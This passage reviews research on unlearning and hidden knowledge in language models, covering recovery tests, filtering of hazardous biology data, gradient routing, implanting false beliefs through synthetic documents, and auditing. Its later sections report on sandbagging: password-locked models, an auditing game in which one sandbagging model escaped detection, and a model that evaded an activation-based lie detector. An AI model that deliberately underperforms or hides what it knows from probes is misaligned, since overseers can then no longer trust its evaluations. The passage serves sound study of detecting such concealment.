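Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the test estimates it. Researchers make the model unlearn a set of facts and split the set at random into T and V. They retrain the model on the facts in T, then measure its accuracy on those in V. The facts must be independent, so that none can be worked out from the others. If accuracy on V returns, those answers must have survived in the weights, because the retraining cannot have taught them.

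For example, researchers might make a model unlearn fifty capital cities and then retrain it on forty of them, including Tokyo and Ottawa but not Canberra. If the retrained model can name Australia's capital, it had kept the fact, because retraining on the other forty doesn't teach it that Canberra is the capital. The retraining only undid a general tendency not to give capitals. Ordinary relearning tests retrain on the fact itself, so it can be hard to tell whether the model had kept the fact or learned it again from the retraining.

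Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One set of facts gave the years of twentieth-century events, another came from a general-knowledge benchmark, and a third came from Li and colleagues' questions, with overlapping ones removed. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for measurement. The unlearning used ordinary prose while the retraining used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by suppressing one format. Deeb and Roger compared RMU with two other methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on random wrong answers, which is closest to what happened to the Canberra model.

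They measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

All three methods had recovery rates above 88% on facts from pretraining when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The rate slightly overstates recovery, since guessing among four choices already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one scored 70% after the recovery attempt, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the model would have regained only 82% of the original's accuracy above guessing. Most of the knowledge had survived by either measure. Deeb and Roger also tested a copy of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU and released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy. The low probe readings on such models therefore did not prove that the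 knowledge was gone.

Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the event years. The need to preserve other skills therefore does not explain the failure to remove them.

The results were different when the researchers first taught Llama invented names and birth years by fine-tuning. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%, which is little better than guessing. This is probably because fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining, and these are easier to reverse. The facts about invented authors in TOFU are also learned through fine-tuning, so good results on it, including NPO's, may overstate how well a method removes facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger did not test NPO.

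Two checks support the method. A version of Llama that had not previously been trained on the invented birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T, so learning the facts in T barely helps a model guess those in V. The researchers also built a model known to retain the facts it concealed. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to conceal some of those years. Its accuracy on the concealed years was 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

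A failure to recover the facts would be weaker evidence that they were removed. Unlearning might hide each fact in a different way, so that undoing this for some facts would not restore the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts. Deeb and Roger call all the recovered knowledge hidden, but in the terms used here it is disabled unless some prompt also brings it out. Whether an unlearned model can still recognise a fact it no longer states is a separate question.

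### Why imitating an ignorant model is not enough

Later work found that the problem is not just the choice of unlearning method. An ideal output-based method would make a model behave exactly like one that had never seen the unwanted material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether that would be enough.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two gave almost identical outputs. As a comparison, they trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the English-only model in the same way. All three models now behaved alike, and all were poor at Korean.

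When the researchers trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model quickly regained the language, while the model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division and the retained skill was addition and subtraction. The old knowledge had remained in the weights despite nearly perfect agreement in outputs, as the mathematics of fine-tuning suggested it could, and a small amount of training restored it.

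### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network

The third network in that experiment suggests a remedy. Distillation, which developers often use to make smaller and cheaper models, trains one network to reproduce another's output probabilities. Lee and colleagues propose applying unlearning to a model first and then distilling it into a network with random weights. The new network starts without the unwanted knowledge and can learn only what the unlearned model's outputs reveal.

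They tried this with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and a method that makes the model spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads unwanted text. With each method, the distilled network relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the unlearned model it came from, and in some cases about as slowly as a network never trained on it. RMU gave weaker results on arithmetic. Before distillation, the RMU model still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the even-spreading method. The result of distillation evidently depends on how well the unlearning step removes the unwanted skill while preserving the wanted one.

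The main drawback is cost, since training a network from random weights is close to repeating pretraining. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of discarding it, then repair it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α determines how much of the old model survives. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 only noise remains. More damage made relearning slower but required more training to repair. For Korean, α = 0.2 already helped noticeably, while for arithmetic the benefit became meaningful only from about 0.55.

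At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. That is still a lot of computation, but the method reduces labelling much more. Developers had to identify only 0.01% of the pretraining text as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires a decision about all of it. If a company already plans to distil a model for other reasons, unlearning first would add little extra work.

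Distillation came close to meeting the standard for removed knowledge in these small experiments, but the evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the damage-and-repair method to Gemma-2-2B, using Li and colleagues' questions on biology and computer security. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its general-knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the model too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original pretraining. They also had no version of Gemma that had never seen the hazardous material to compare it with, so the experiment could show slower relearning but not removal.

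## Preventing a belief from forming, or replacing it

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge, and most methods leave some of it in the weights. Developers can avoid this by removing the relevant text from the pretraining data, or by letting the model learn from that text during pretraining only in weights that they will later delete. If the model is already trained, they can try to replace a belief by training the model further on documents that treat a falsehood as true.

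### Filtering the training data

If a model never reads that Canberra is Australia's capital, it has no such belief to conceal unless it can infer the fact. In practice, it is hard to find every mention of a fact among hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured success with the biology questions from Li and colleagues' benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

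Their filter first counts how many terms in each document appear on a blocklist, which includes words such as "pathogen". A language model compiled the list from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then checks the rest and discards those it rates as probably hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

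O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest version removed every document the keyword search flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage only and removed 5.0% of the documents there. They found no loss of ability on standard tests outside biology.

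Showing that a model lacks knowledge is hard because it can beat chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the benchmark's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also wrote a version in which the model never sees the choices together, and compared the probability it assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

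The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text. They report substantial resistance even after 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier defences. Since a well-filtered model never had the knowledge, the experiment measures how long the model takes to learn it more or less from scratch.

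Another test is better evidence that the filtered models had little knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazardous biology, so, as in Deeb and Roger's test, any knowledge that reappeared could not have come from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations for hazardous text, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

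Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. A model that had never read about Australia's capital would still answer "Canberra" if the prompt contained an encyclopedia entry about it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A filtered model's ability to use supplied information is a weakness if anyone can download the model, but it can be useful to a company that runs the model itself and wants to give sensitive material only to users it trusts.

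O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 10,000 steps is not much for an attacker who can already run a hundred. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, since Li and colleagues' benchmark and its accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make. The biggest drawback for the developer is having to decide in advance what to filter. If a company discovers after pretraining that some knowledge is dangerous, it has to train the model again to filter that knowledge out.

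### Confining knowledge to weights that developers can delete

Filters miss some hazardous text and remove some harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that O'Brien and colleagues' hazardous-biology classifier catches 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. A more lenient threshold would keep more harmless text but also let more hazardous text through.

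Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method that tolerates missed documents. The model trains on everything, but developers control which weights each piece of text can change. For one training example, let G(v) be the gradient signal that reaches step v of the computation. Gradient routing computes it as

G(v) = sum over u of α(v, u) × G(u) × ∂u/∂v

where the u are the later steps that use v's output, and α is a number the developers choose for each connection. In ordinary training every α is 1. Setting α to 0 blocks the signal along that connection, so the example cannot change the weights behind it by that route. The model still makes its predictions with all its weights, because α affects only learning.

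Cloud and colleagues remove a subject from a model by adding neurons, training the model so that text on the subject mainly changes the weights of those neurons, and then deleting the neurons. A short period of ordinary training repairs the damage. They tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories, which made up a fifth of the data, were those containing words such as "forest" or "tree".

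When the researchers labelled every unwanted story, filtering was more robust than gradient routing. When they left some of those stories unlabelled, and so treated them as ordinary training text, gradient routing did better, both immediately after the deletion and after retraining on 64 forest stories. However, gradient routing also worsened the model's performance on the other stories, and the more text the researchers routed, the worse it got.

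Cloud and colleagues attribute this tolerance to an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned to predict something from labelled text, they also help to predict it in unlabelled text, which leaves the other weights less to learn. Suppose the reserved weights already give "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 when an unlabelled article mentions Australia's capital. The loss is −ln p, so the push on the score for "Canberra" is 1 − p, or 0.05. In a filtered model that has not learned the fact and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.1, the push would be 0.9, eighteen times as large.

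Two of their experiments support this explanation. In one, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the activations of a larger model. Related words that they had not routed, including "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that number. In the other, they tested a design that splits the network into separate modules and uses only one at a time in each layer. Unlabelled forest stories never passed through the reserved module, so the rest of the network learned them. Removal therefore failed unless every story had a label.

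Routing isolated knowledge less cleanly in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words about viruses and genetics, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text. After a brief repair and retraining on two hazardous documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous text and 0.03 above on ordinary text, so the method had removed a little that was specific to the subject.

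Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter successor called selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserve 64 of the several thousand neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which are the components that draw on earlier tokens. They then divide the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved only |
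| Labelled as safe | Ordinary only | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on the safe text teaches the model to work without its reserved weights, so deleting them later does less damage. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations, which also changes what earlier layers learn. Selective gradient masking calculates every gradient as usual, then discards the updates to ordinary weights instead of applying them.

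To test how well this works when labels are missing, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English text plus 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the ordinary weights. With filtering the figure is 100% by definition, because the model learns from every document the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though all of these models are tiny.

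A more realistic test tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The labels applied to whole articles, so an article on medicine could contain biology without being labeled as biology. The test compared selective gradient masking with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Shilov and colleagues then measured how much training on a mixture containing biology the model needed to match one that had never lost it.

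| Method | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Removing biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Removing biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, the method works about as well as never showing the model the articles. The comparison slightly overstates the method's success, because the model was also somewhat worse at everything else and so had more to regain. Shilov and colleagues give figures of both 5% and 6% for the extra computation it needed to match an ordinary model's general ability. They judged removal by how well the models predicted text, because models this small cannot answer benchmark questions about hazardous biology. They expect that, as with filtering, the model could still use information supplied in a prompt.

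One advantage over filtering is that a single training run produces two models. The developer can keep the complete model for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and release the one without the reserved weights.

### Training on documents that assert a falsehood

Developers can also try to replace a belief in a finished model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply models hold beliefs that researchers implant this way. One such belief was that cakes should bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F.

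The procedure, called synthetic document finetuning, begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model then lists kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes specific examples, and writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model.

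They implanted 24 false claims, which they sorted by how plausible the claims would be to the model beforehand.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
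| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For comparison, they stated each claim in the most convincing of 20 system prompts and tried a method that edits the weights linking a subject to an attribute.

The first tests measured generality, or whether the model applied the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. The researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models trained on synthetic documents and models given the persuasive prompt usually answered as though the false claim were true. Editing individual links failed because it changed one statement without changing its consequences. Training on paraphrases of a single description, instead of varied documents, worked almost as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones.

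The two successful methods, prompting and training on synthetic documents, produced beliefs that differed in how well they withstood challenge. The researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the other model by citing details from the invented world. Giving Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, more time to think made almost no difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an intermediate method, which trains a model to accept whatever facts a prompt lists. The resulting beliefs last longer than those from ordinary prompting, but hold up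 less well in a long argument than those from synthetic documents.

In the third set of tests, Slocum and colleagues fitted truth probes to the models' internal activations on ordinary facts, then applied the probes to the implanted claims. Except for the most egregious claims, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. The same was true of the prompted models, even though they often abandoned the claim under pressure. A truth probe can therefore show that a model currently represents a claim as true, but not how firmly the model will hold to it.

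In a harder test, the researchers looked for any direction that could expose the falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained a probe to separate true from false on every subject but one, which they kept for testing. The probe recognised most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where it succeeded, it may have detected a trace of the synthetic documents' wording rather than disbelief in the model. Those documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

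Training fails to instil falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that a model gives the false answer to a multiple-choice question before any training predicts fairly well how deeply it will believe the claim afterwards (r² of about 0.6 on most tests). A developer who wanted the Canberra model to believe that Sydney is the capital could measure this probability first. The result is hard to guess, because a country's capital is basic knowledge but this mistake is common.

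Labelling documents as false does little to stop a model from believing them. When Slocum and colleagues began each document with a statement that its contents were false and meant to mislead a model, belief fell only for the egregious claims. The belief disappeared, however, when they trained the model on conversations with a prompt telling it to pretend, then removed the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues had less success with a similar approach. They had a language model rewrite their hazardous biology texts with errors, then added the results to the final stage of training. This did not reliably improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the texts taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better, and that introducing errors one document at a time did not produce a coherent false belief. Slocum and colleagues' documents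 all described one invented world, and in their tests consistency with that world mattered more than realism.

Implanting a falsehood doesn't necessarily remove the fact either. In one transcript, Qwen acknowledged that 350°F was common advice before settling on 450°F. It might have retained this from pretraining or learned it from the synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues set out to measure how deeply models hold the new belief, not whether the old one can still be extracted. A model trained to believe that Sydney is Australia's capital might still store "Canberra" as the answer other people give.

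### Working out what the training text leaves out

All of these methods target a fact, but other facts can be evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer something that its training text never states. They invented code names for five cities, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city giving its distance or direction from known cities. One statement put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the coded city, so the model could not just adopt a neighbour's location.

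When the researchers asked which city the code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also use the answer to choose a common food in the city, giving the correct one a probability of 57% even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the statements in a prompt instead of being trained on them, so the trained model had probably inferred the city during training.

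Suppose developers delete every sentence that names Canberra as Australia's capital, but leave clues such as the location of the parliament and the embassies. Each clue may be weak, but they add up. Say that the model would otherwise consider Sydney, the largest city, ten times as likely as Canberra to be the capital, and that each of three independent clues is four times as probable if the capital is Canberra. The odds in favour of Canberra become

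4 × 4 × 4 / 10 = 6.4

which is a probability of 86%. Removing one clue lowers this to 62%, and removing two lowers it to 29%. The developers would have to delete most of what the model could learn about Canberra before it favoured Sydney.

Treutlein and colleagues were cautious about generalizing their result. Their training text contained little except the clues, which in ordinary text would be scattered among irrelevant material. The models were unreliable on more complex problems, and the researchers thought they were unlikely to infer anything dangerous in practice. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and both models are now several generations old, so their failures are little reassurance about current models.

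The problem affects each method differently. A filter can remove the clues as well as the fact, but useful knowledge is lost too, as when Shilov and colleagues' stricter filter removed medicine and chemistry along with biology. Gradient routing may absorb some related material into the reserved weights, but after those weights are deleted, a model can repeat the inference from whatever remains. Synthetic documents can explain the clues away, for instance by describing a parliament that sits in Canberra for historical reasons while Sydney remains the capital. This makes it somewhat harder for the model to infer the truth than if the fact were only missing from its knowledge.

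### Why filtering leaves the truth direction in place

Filtering out a fact does not prevent a model from representing truth in general. That representation comes from the way true statements cluster together and false ones cluster together, a pattern found in text on every subject. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity. Truth is like toxicity in this respect, because discarding 8% of the documents leaves the pattern in the rest.

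Developers would have to break the pattern to prevent the representation itself from forming. Ravfogel and colleagues' small model still formed a truth direction when only one example in a thousand was random, and no filter for a large body of text is likely to be more accurate than that. Scattering falsehoods evenly through the data would also break the pattern, but the model would learn less from it.

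A model trained on filtered data that has not inferred Australia's capital would still separate true from false statements about other countries. A probe's reading for "The capital of Australia is Canberra" should depend on how plausible the sentence sounds to the model. Implanting a false belief also leaves the general representation working. Slocum and colleagues fitted their probes to the edited models, and those probes could still tell ordinary true statements from false ones. The training had only changed whether particular claims were classified as true or false.

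### Whether a wrong belief is better than a hidden one

Implanting falsehoods is therefore a strange way to fix a model that conceals what it knows. If synthetic documents made the Canberra model represent Sydney as the capital, its answer "Sydney" would become honest in Friedl and colleagues' sense but would still be false, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

Replacing a belief might well leave the user worse off than concealing it. A model that only conceals that Canberra is Australia's capital might still plan a visit to the national parliament correctly, while one that believed the capital was Sydney could send the visitor to the wrong city. Slocum and colleagues count it as a success when an implanted belief generalizes, but this also spreads the error, which reached oven software and bakery budgets in their tests. The right prompt may also reveal a concealed fact, whereas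 the implanted beliefs mostly survived both argument and instructions to reconsider.

The objection has less force in some cases. Researchers use models with known false beliefs to test whether auditors can discover those beliefs, and nobody relies on these models for advice. Such tests still need care, because asking an edited model whether it holds any surprising beliefs often reveals the implanted one. A false belief about weapons might be desirable, since instructions based on it would fail. But people working on vaccines and treatments may need the same facts, and O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to corrupt this kind of knowledge did not work.

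The objection seems right for facts that ordinary users depend on, where ignorance is the safer result. A filtered model might also guess "Sydney", but a sentence in the prompt could correct it, whereas a model that had learned "Sydney" as the answer might dispute the correction.

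## How to test whether knowledge is hidden, disabled or removed

Suppose a company claims that its model no longer knows that Canberra is Australia's capital, and an auditor with access to the weights has to check. The auditor can ask the model, look for prompts that draw the answer out, read the activations, set tasks that depend on the fact, and finally retrain the model. Working roughly in that order leaves retraining, which takes the most work, until last. If any step brings the answer out, the knowledge survived. A step that finds nothing rules out only what it could have detected, so the auditor can conclude that the knowledge was removed only if every step finds nothing.

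One fact is too few to test, because a model can guess a country's capital correctly. The auditor needs a set of facts that all went through the same training.

### Confirming that the model had the knowledge

The auditor first checks that the base model reliably answers the question, because training can't remove knowledge the model never had. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Hiskias Dingeto counts a multiple-choice question as known only if the base model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. With four options, the correct answer appears once in each position, so a model that always picks the first option gets only one rotation right. A model that guesses at random gets all four right about once in 256 questions. Questions the base model fails can't be used to test removal, but they are worth keeping because they show what results the later tests give when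 a model doesn't know the answer.

This step also checks the auditor's own software. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught invented facts to GPT-2, a small early language model. An error in how his code handled prompts of different lengths made the model appear to know only 38% of the facts he planned to remove. After he corrected the code, the figure was 100%. If he had tested only the unlearned models, he could have mistaken the effect of this error for successful forgetting.

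### Asking in different ways

The auditor next asks for each fact in several wordings, formats and languages. Supplying the opening words of the answer is especially useful. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, doing this recovered supposedly forgotten names about 90% of the time. The auditor can also try methods that worked on censored models, such as placing unrelated truthful answers before the question or giving the model an unfinished document to continue.

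A prompt must not supply the knowledge it is meant to reveal. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair test of its French, but giving it a French dictionary is not. Similarly, the auditor may ask the Canberra model to answer as a geography teacher, but may not quote an encyclopedia entry on Australia. If a fair prompt produces correct answers more often than guessing would, the knowledge is hidden. If no fair prompt does, the knowledge may still be hidden, because a better prompt may exist.

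Kaleem tested whether a model's failure to answer can distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge by building models whose state he knew. He invented 156 people and assigned each a birth city from a list of twelve. One model learned the birth cities of 108 of them. Another never saw the facts about 48 of those people. A third learned everything and then went through unlearning that could change only its upper layers, so the facts encoded in its lower layers were unchanged. When asked for the 48 birth cities, the model with suppressed knowledge and the model without it were almost impossible to tell apart, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 for the familiar wordings and 0.51 to 0.58 for paraphrases, where 0.5 means no difference.

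The probabilities behind the answers were more revealing. Nothing would lead a model that has never encountered a person to rate that person's true birth city below the other eleven, but every unlearned model in the study gave the correct city a far lower probability than the never-taught model did. The smallest gap was in a copy of Qwen3-0.6B unlearned with RMU, where the probability was typically about 2,400 times lower. Most of this drop occurred only for the forgotten people, not for people whom no model had learned about.

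This test needs only output probabilities and a comparison model. An unusually improbable answer can reveal which answer the training targeted. If it does, the model still carries information about the fact, so the knowledge hasn't been removed under Deeb and Roger's strict definition. This doesn't show that the model can use the fact.

Accuracy well below chance also suggests that a model still has the knowledge. If it gets only 10% of four-option questions right, when guessing would get about 25%, it is probably identifying the correct answers and avoiding them. This inference holds only for questions that the training did not cover, because a model can memorise wrong answers to the questions it was trained on.

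### Models that underperform on purpose

Failed prompts are least informative when a model may be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability in an evaluation. To study this, Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models by fine-tuning capable models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Strong answers with the password prove that the model has the ability, so researchers can check whether an auditing method finds it without the password.

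Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team prepare five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team of auditors try to identify those two. In the first phase, the auditors could use transcripts, prompts and probes but could not train the models. They identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three models that did not sandbag.

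The sandbagger the auditors missed, called Cedar, had learned to imitate a real weaker model, and its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Prompts meant to draw out its full ability helped it less than they helped some honest models. Deception probes gave consistently high readings on Cedar, but the auditors did not trust them, partly because the probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as using double negatives, that the other team had trained into some models.

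One of the honest models was a small model padded with layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of its apparent size to perform better, and mistook its weakness for concealment. Evidence of what the model could do before the training under study would have prevented this mistake, but an auditor who receives only a finished model may not have that evidence.

### The recognition test

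Dingeto's method for reading concealed answers adapts a technique from criminal investigation. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to the detail the suspect recognises. Dingeto shows a model a question with its possible answers and examines the model's activations to find the answer it recognises.

The method needs a few questions that the model knows and answers honestly. For each option, it records the activation x at the option's last token in a chosen layer. It then subtracts the average activation over the wrong options, or distractors, from the activation over the correct one, and averages the result over all the questions:

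w = average of [x_correct − average of x_distractor]

Anything the options share, such as the topic, cancels in the subtraction. The result, w, is the recognition direction. For a new question, each option j receives a projection score

r_j = x_j · w

and the option with the highest score is the one the model is taken to recognise. In one test, ten questions were enough to find a direction that identified concealed answers 82% of the time.

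To detect concealment, Dingeto compares the highest score with the score of the answer the model gave:

D = max_j r_j − r_given

This divergence, D, is zero when the model gives the answer it recognises most strongly, and large when it recognises one option but states another. Calculating D requires the base model, because Dingeto finds the direction there before applying it to the audited model, but does not require knowing the correct answer to the test question.

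Here is an invented example in which the model answers "Sydney" both times.

| Option | Score when the model conceals the answer | Score after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney (the answer given) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Canberra | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Perth | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Divergence D** | **1.7** | **0.1** |

In the middle column, D is 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7, so "Canberra" scores much higher than the answer the model gives. In the last column, D is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and no option stands out. "Canberra" still scores highest there, but with four options this would happen a quarter of the time by chance, so the auditor has to measure accuracy over many questions.

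Dingeto tried the method on eight models from five families, telling each to contradict what it knew in its answers. He also tested models trained to sandbag and models that had gone through unlearning. Recognition in the table is the method's balanced accuracy at picking out the correct answer, and guessing would score about 0.25.

| Model | Recognition of answers the base model knew | Recognition on unknown questions |
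|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to deceive | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained to sandbag | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, password-locked by other researchers | 0.93 | About 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, unlearned with RMU | 0.39 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unlearned with RMU | 0.36 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unlearned with NPO | 0.38 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |

Recognition stayed high when models concealed answers, but after unlearning it fell to about the level for questions whose answers the models didn't know. The fall was sometimes only partial, as with Zephyr-7B, which still scored 0.51 after NPO. Unlearning sometimes affected other subjects too. When Dingeto unlearned only computer security in Gemma, recognition in biology fell from 0.91 to 0.68.

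To test whether the model uses the recognition direction, Dingeto added a multiple of w to the activations over a wrong option and checked whether the model then chose that option. It did so 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. As another control, he added the direction that promotes the option's letter in the output, and the model never chose the option. The recognition direction must therefore do more than push the model towards writing a particular letter. A second model, Phi-4, chose the steered option 12.2% of the time. The effect is real, but most answers did not change, and Dingeto did not establish that the model needs this direction to answer.

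The divergence was less reliable for individual questions. On the model trained to sandbag, it separated concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector based on the model's outputs. On the password-locked model, the figures were 0.89 and 0.85, and combining the two detectors gave 0.93. Activations helped most when a model stated its false answers confidently. In a test comparing prompted deception with honest answers, the output-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as confidence rose, while the activation-based detector's stayed near 0.95.

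These results come from one single-author preprint, and most of them concern multiple-choice questions. Dingeto has a version for free-form answers that builds the list of options from the model's own samples, but he tested it on only one model, with factual questions.

He also does not claim that the test works on models trained to evade it, and one of his own models did evade it. That model's recognition fell to 0.34, against 0.31 for unknown questions. It still answered 71% of questions correctly when the prompt contained its trigger, but only 11% without the trigger, which is well below chance. The model was evidently still computing the right answers to avoid giving them, even though no probe he tried could read them.

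### What a failed readout leaves open

Dingeto found almost no recognition after RMU, while Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts after the same kind of unlearning. The two results are compatible because Dingeto's "erasure" includes both disabled and removed knowledge. If a model's recognition falls to the level it shows for questions whose answers it doesn't know, it is unlikely to be concealing the knowledge in the ways Dingeto tested, but the knowledge may still be in the weights.

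Kaleem tested the same models with probes and with retraining. His probes had detected the facts in the models with frozen lower layers, so the probes could find suppressed knowledge. On models unlearned with NPO or RMU, the probes did about as badly as on a model that had never learned the facts. He then retrained the models on half of the forgotten people and tested them on the other half. The RMU model improved much more than the never-taught model, with an AUROC of 0.82 between them. The evidence for NPO on Qwen3 is weaker, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.61, and he used only one never-taught model in this test, so chance differences between such models might account for part of the result.

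How far activations move during unlearning does not reliably show what information they still contain. Kaleem checked a rule that counts unlearning as specific if activations for forgotten facts move at least 1.5 times as far as those for unrelated ones. On GPT-2, a LEACE edit failed this test even though it had removed all linear information about the cities. A Qwen3 model passed while its lower layers still held every fact.

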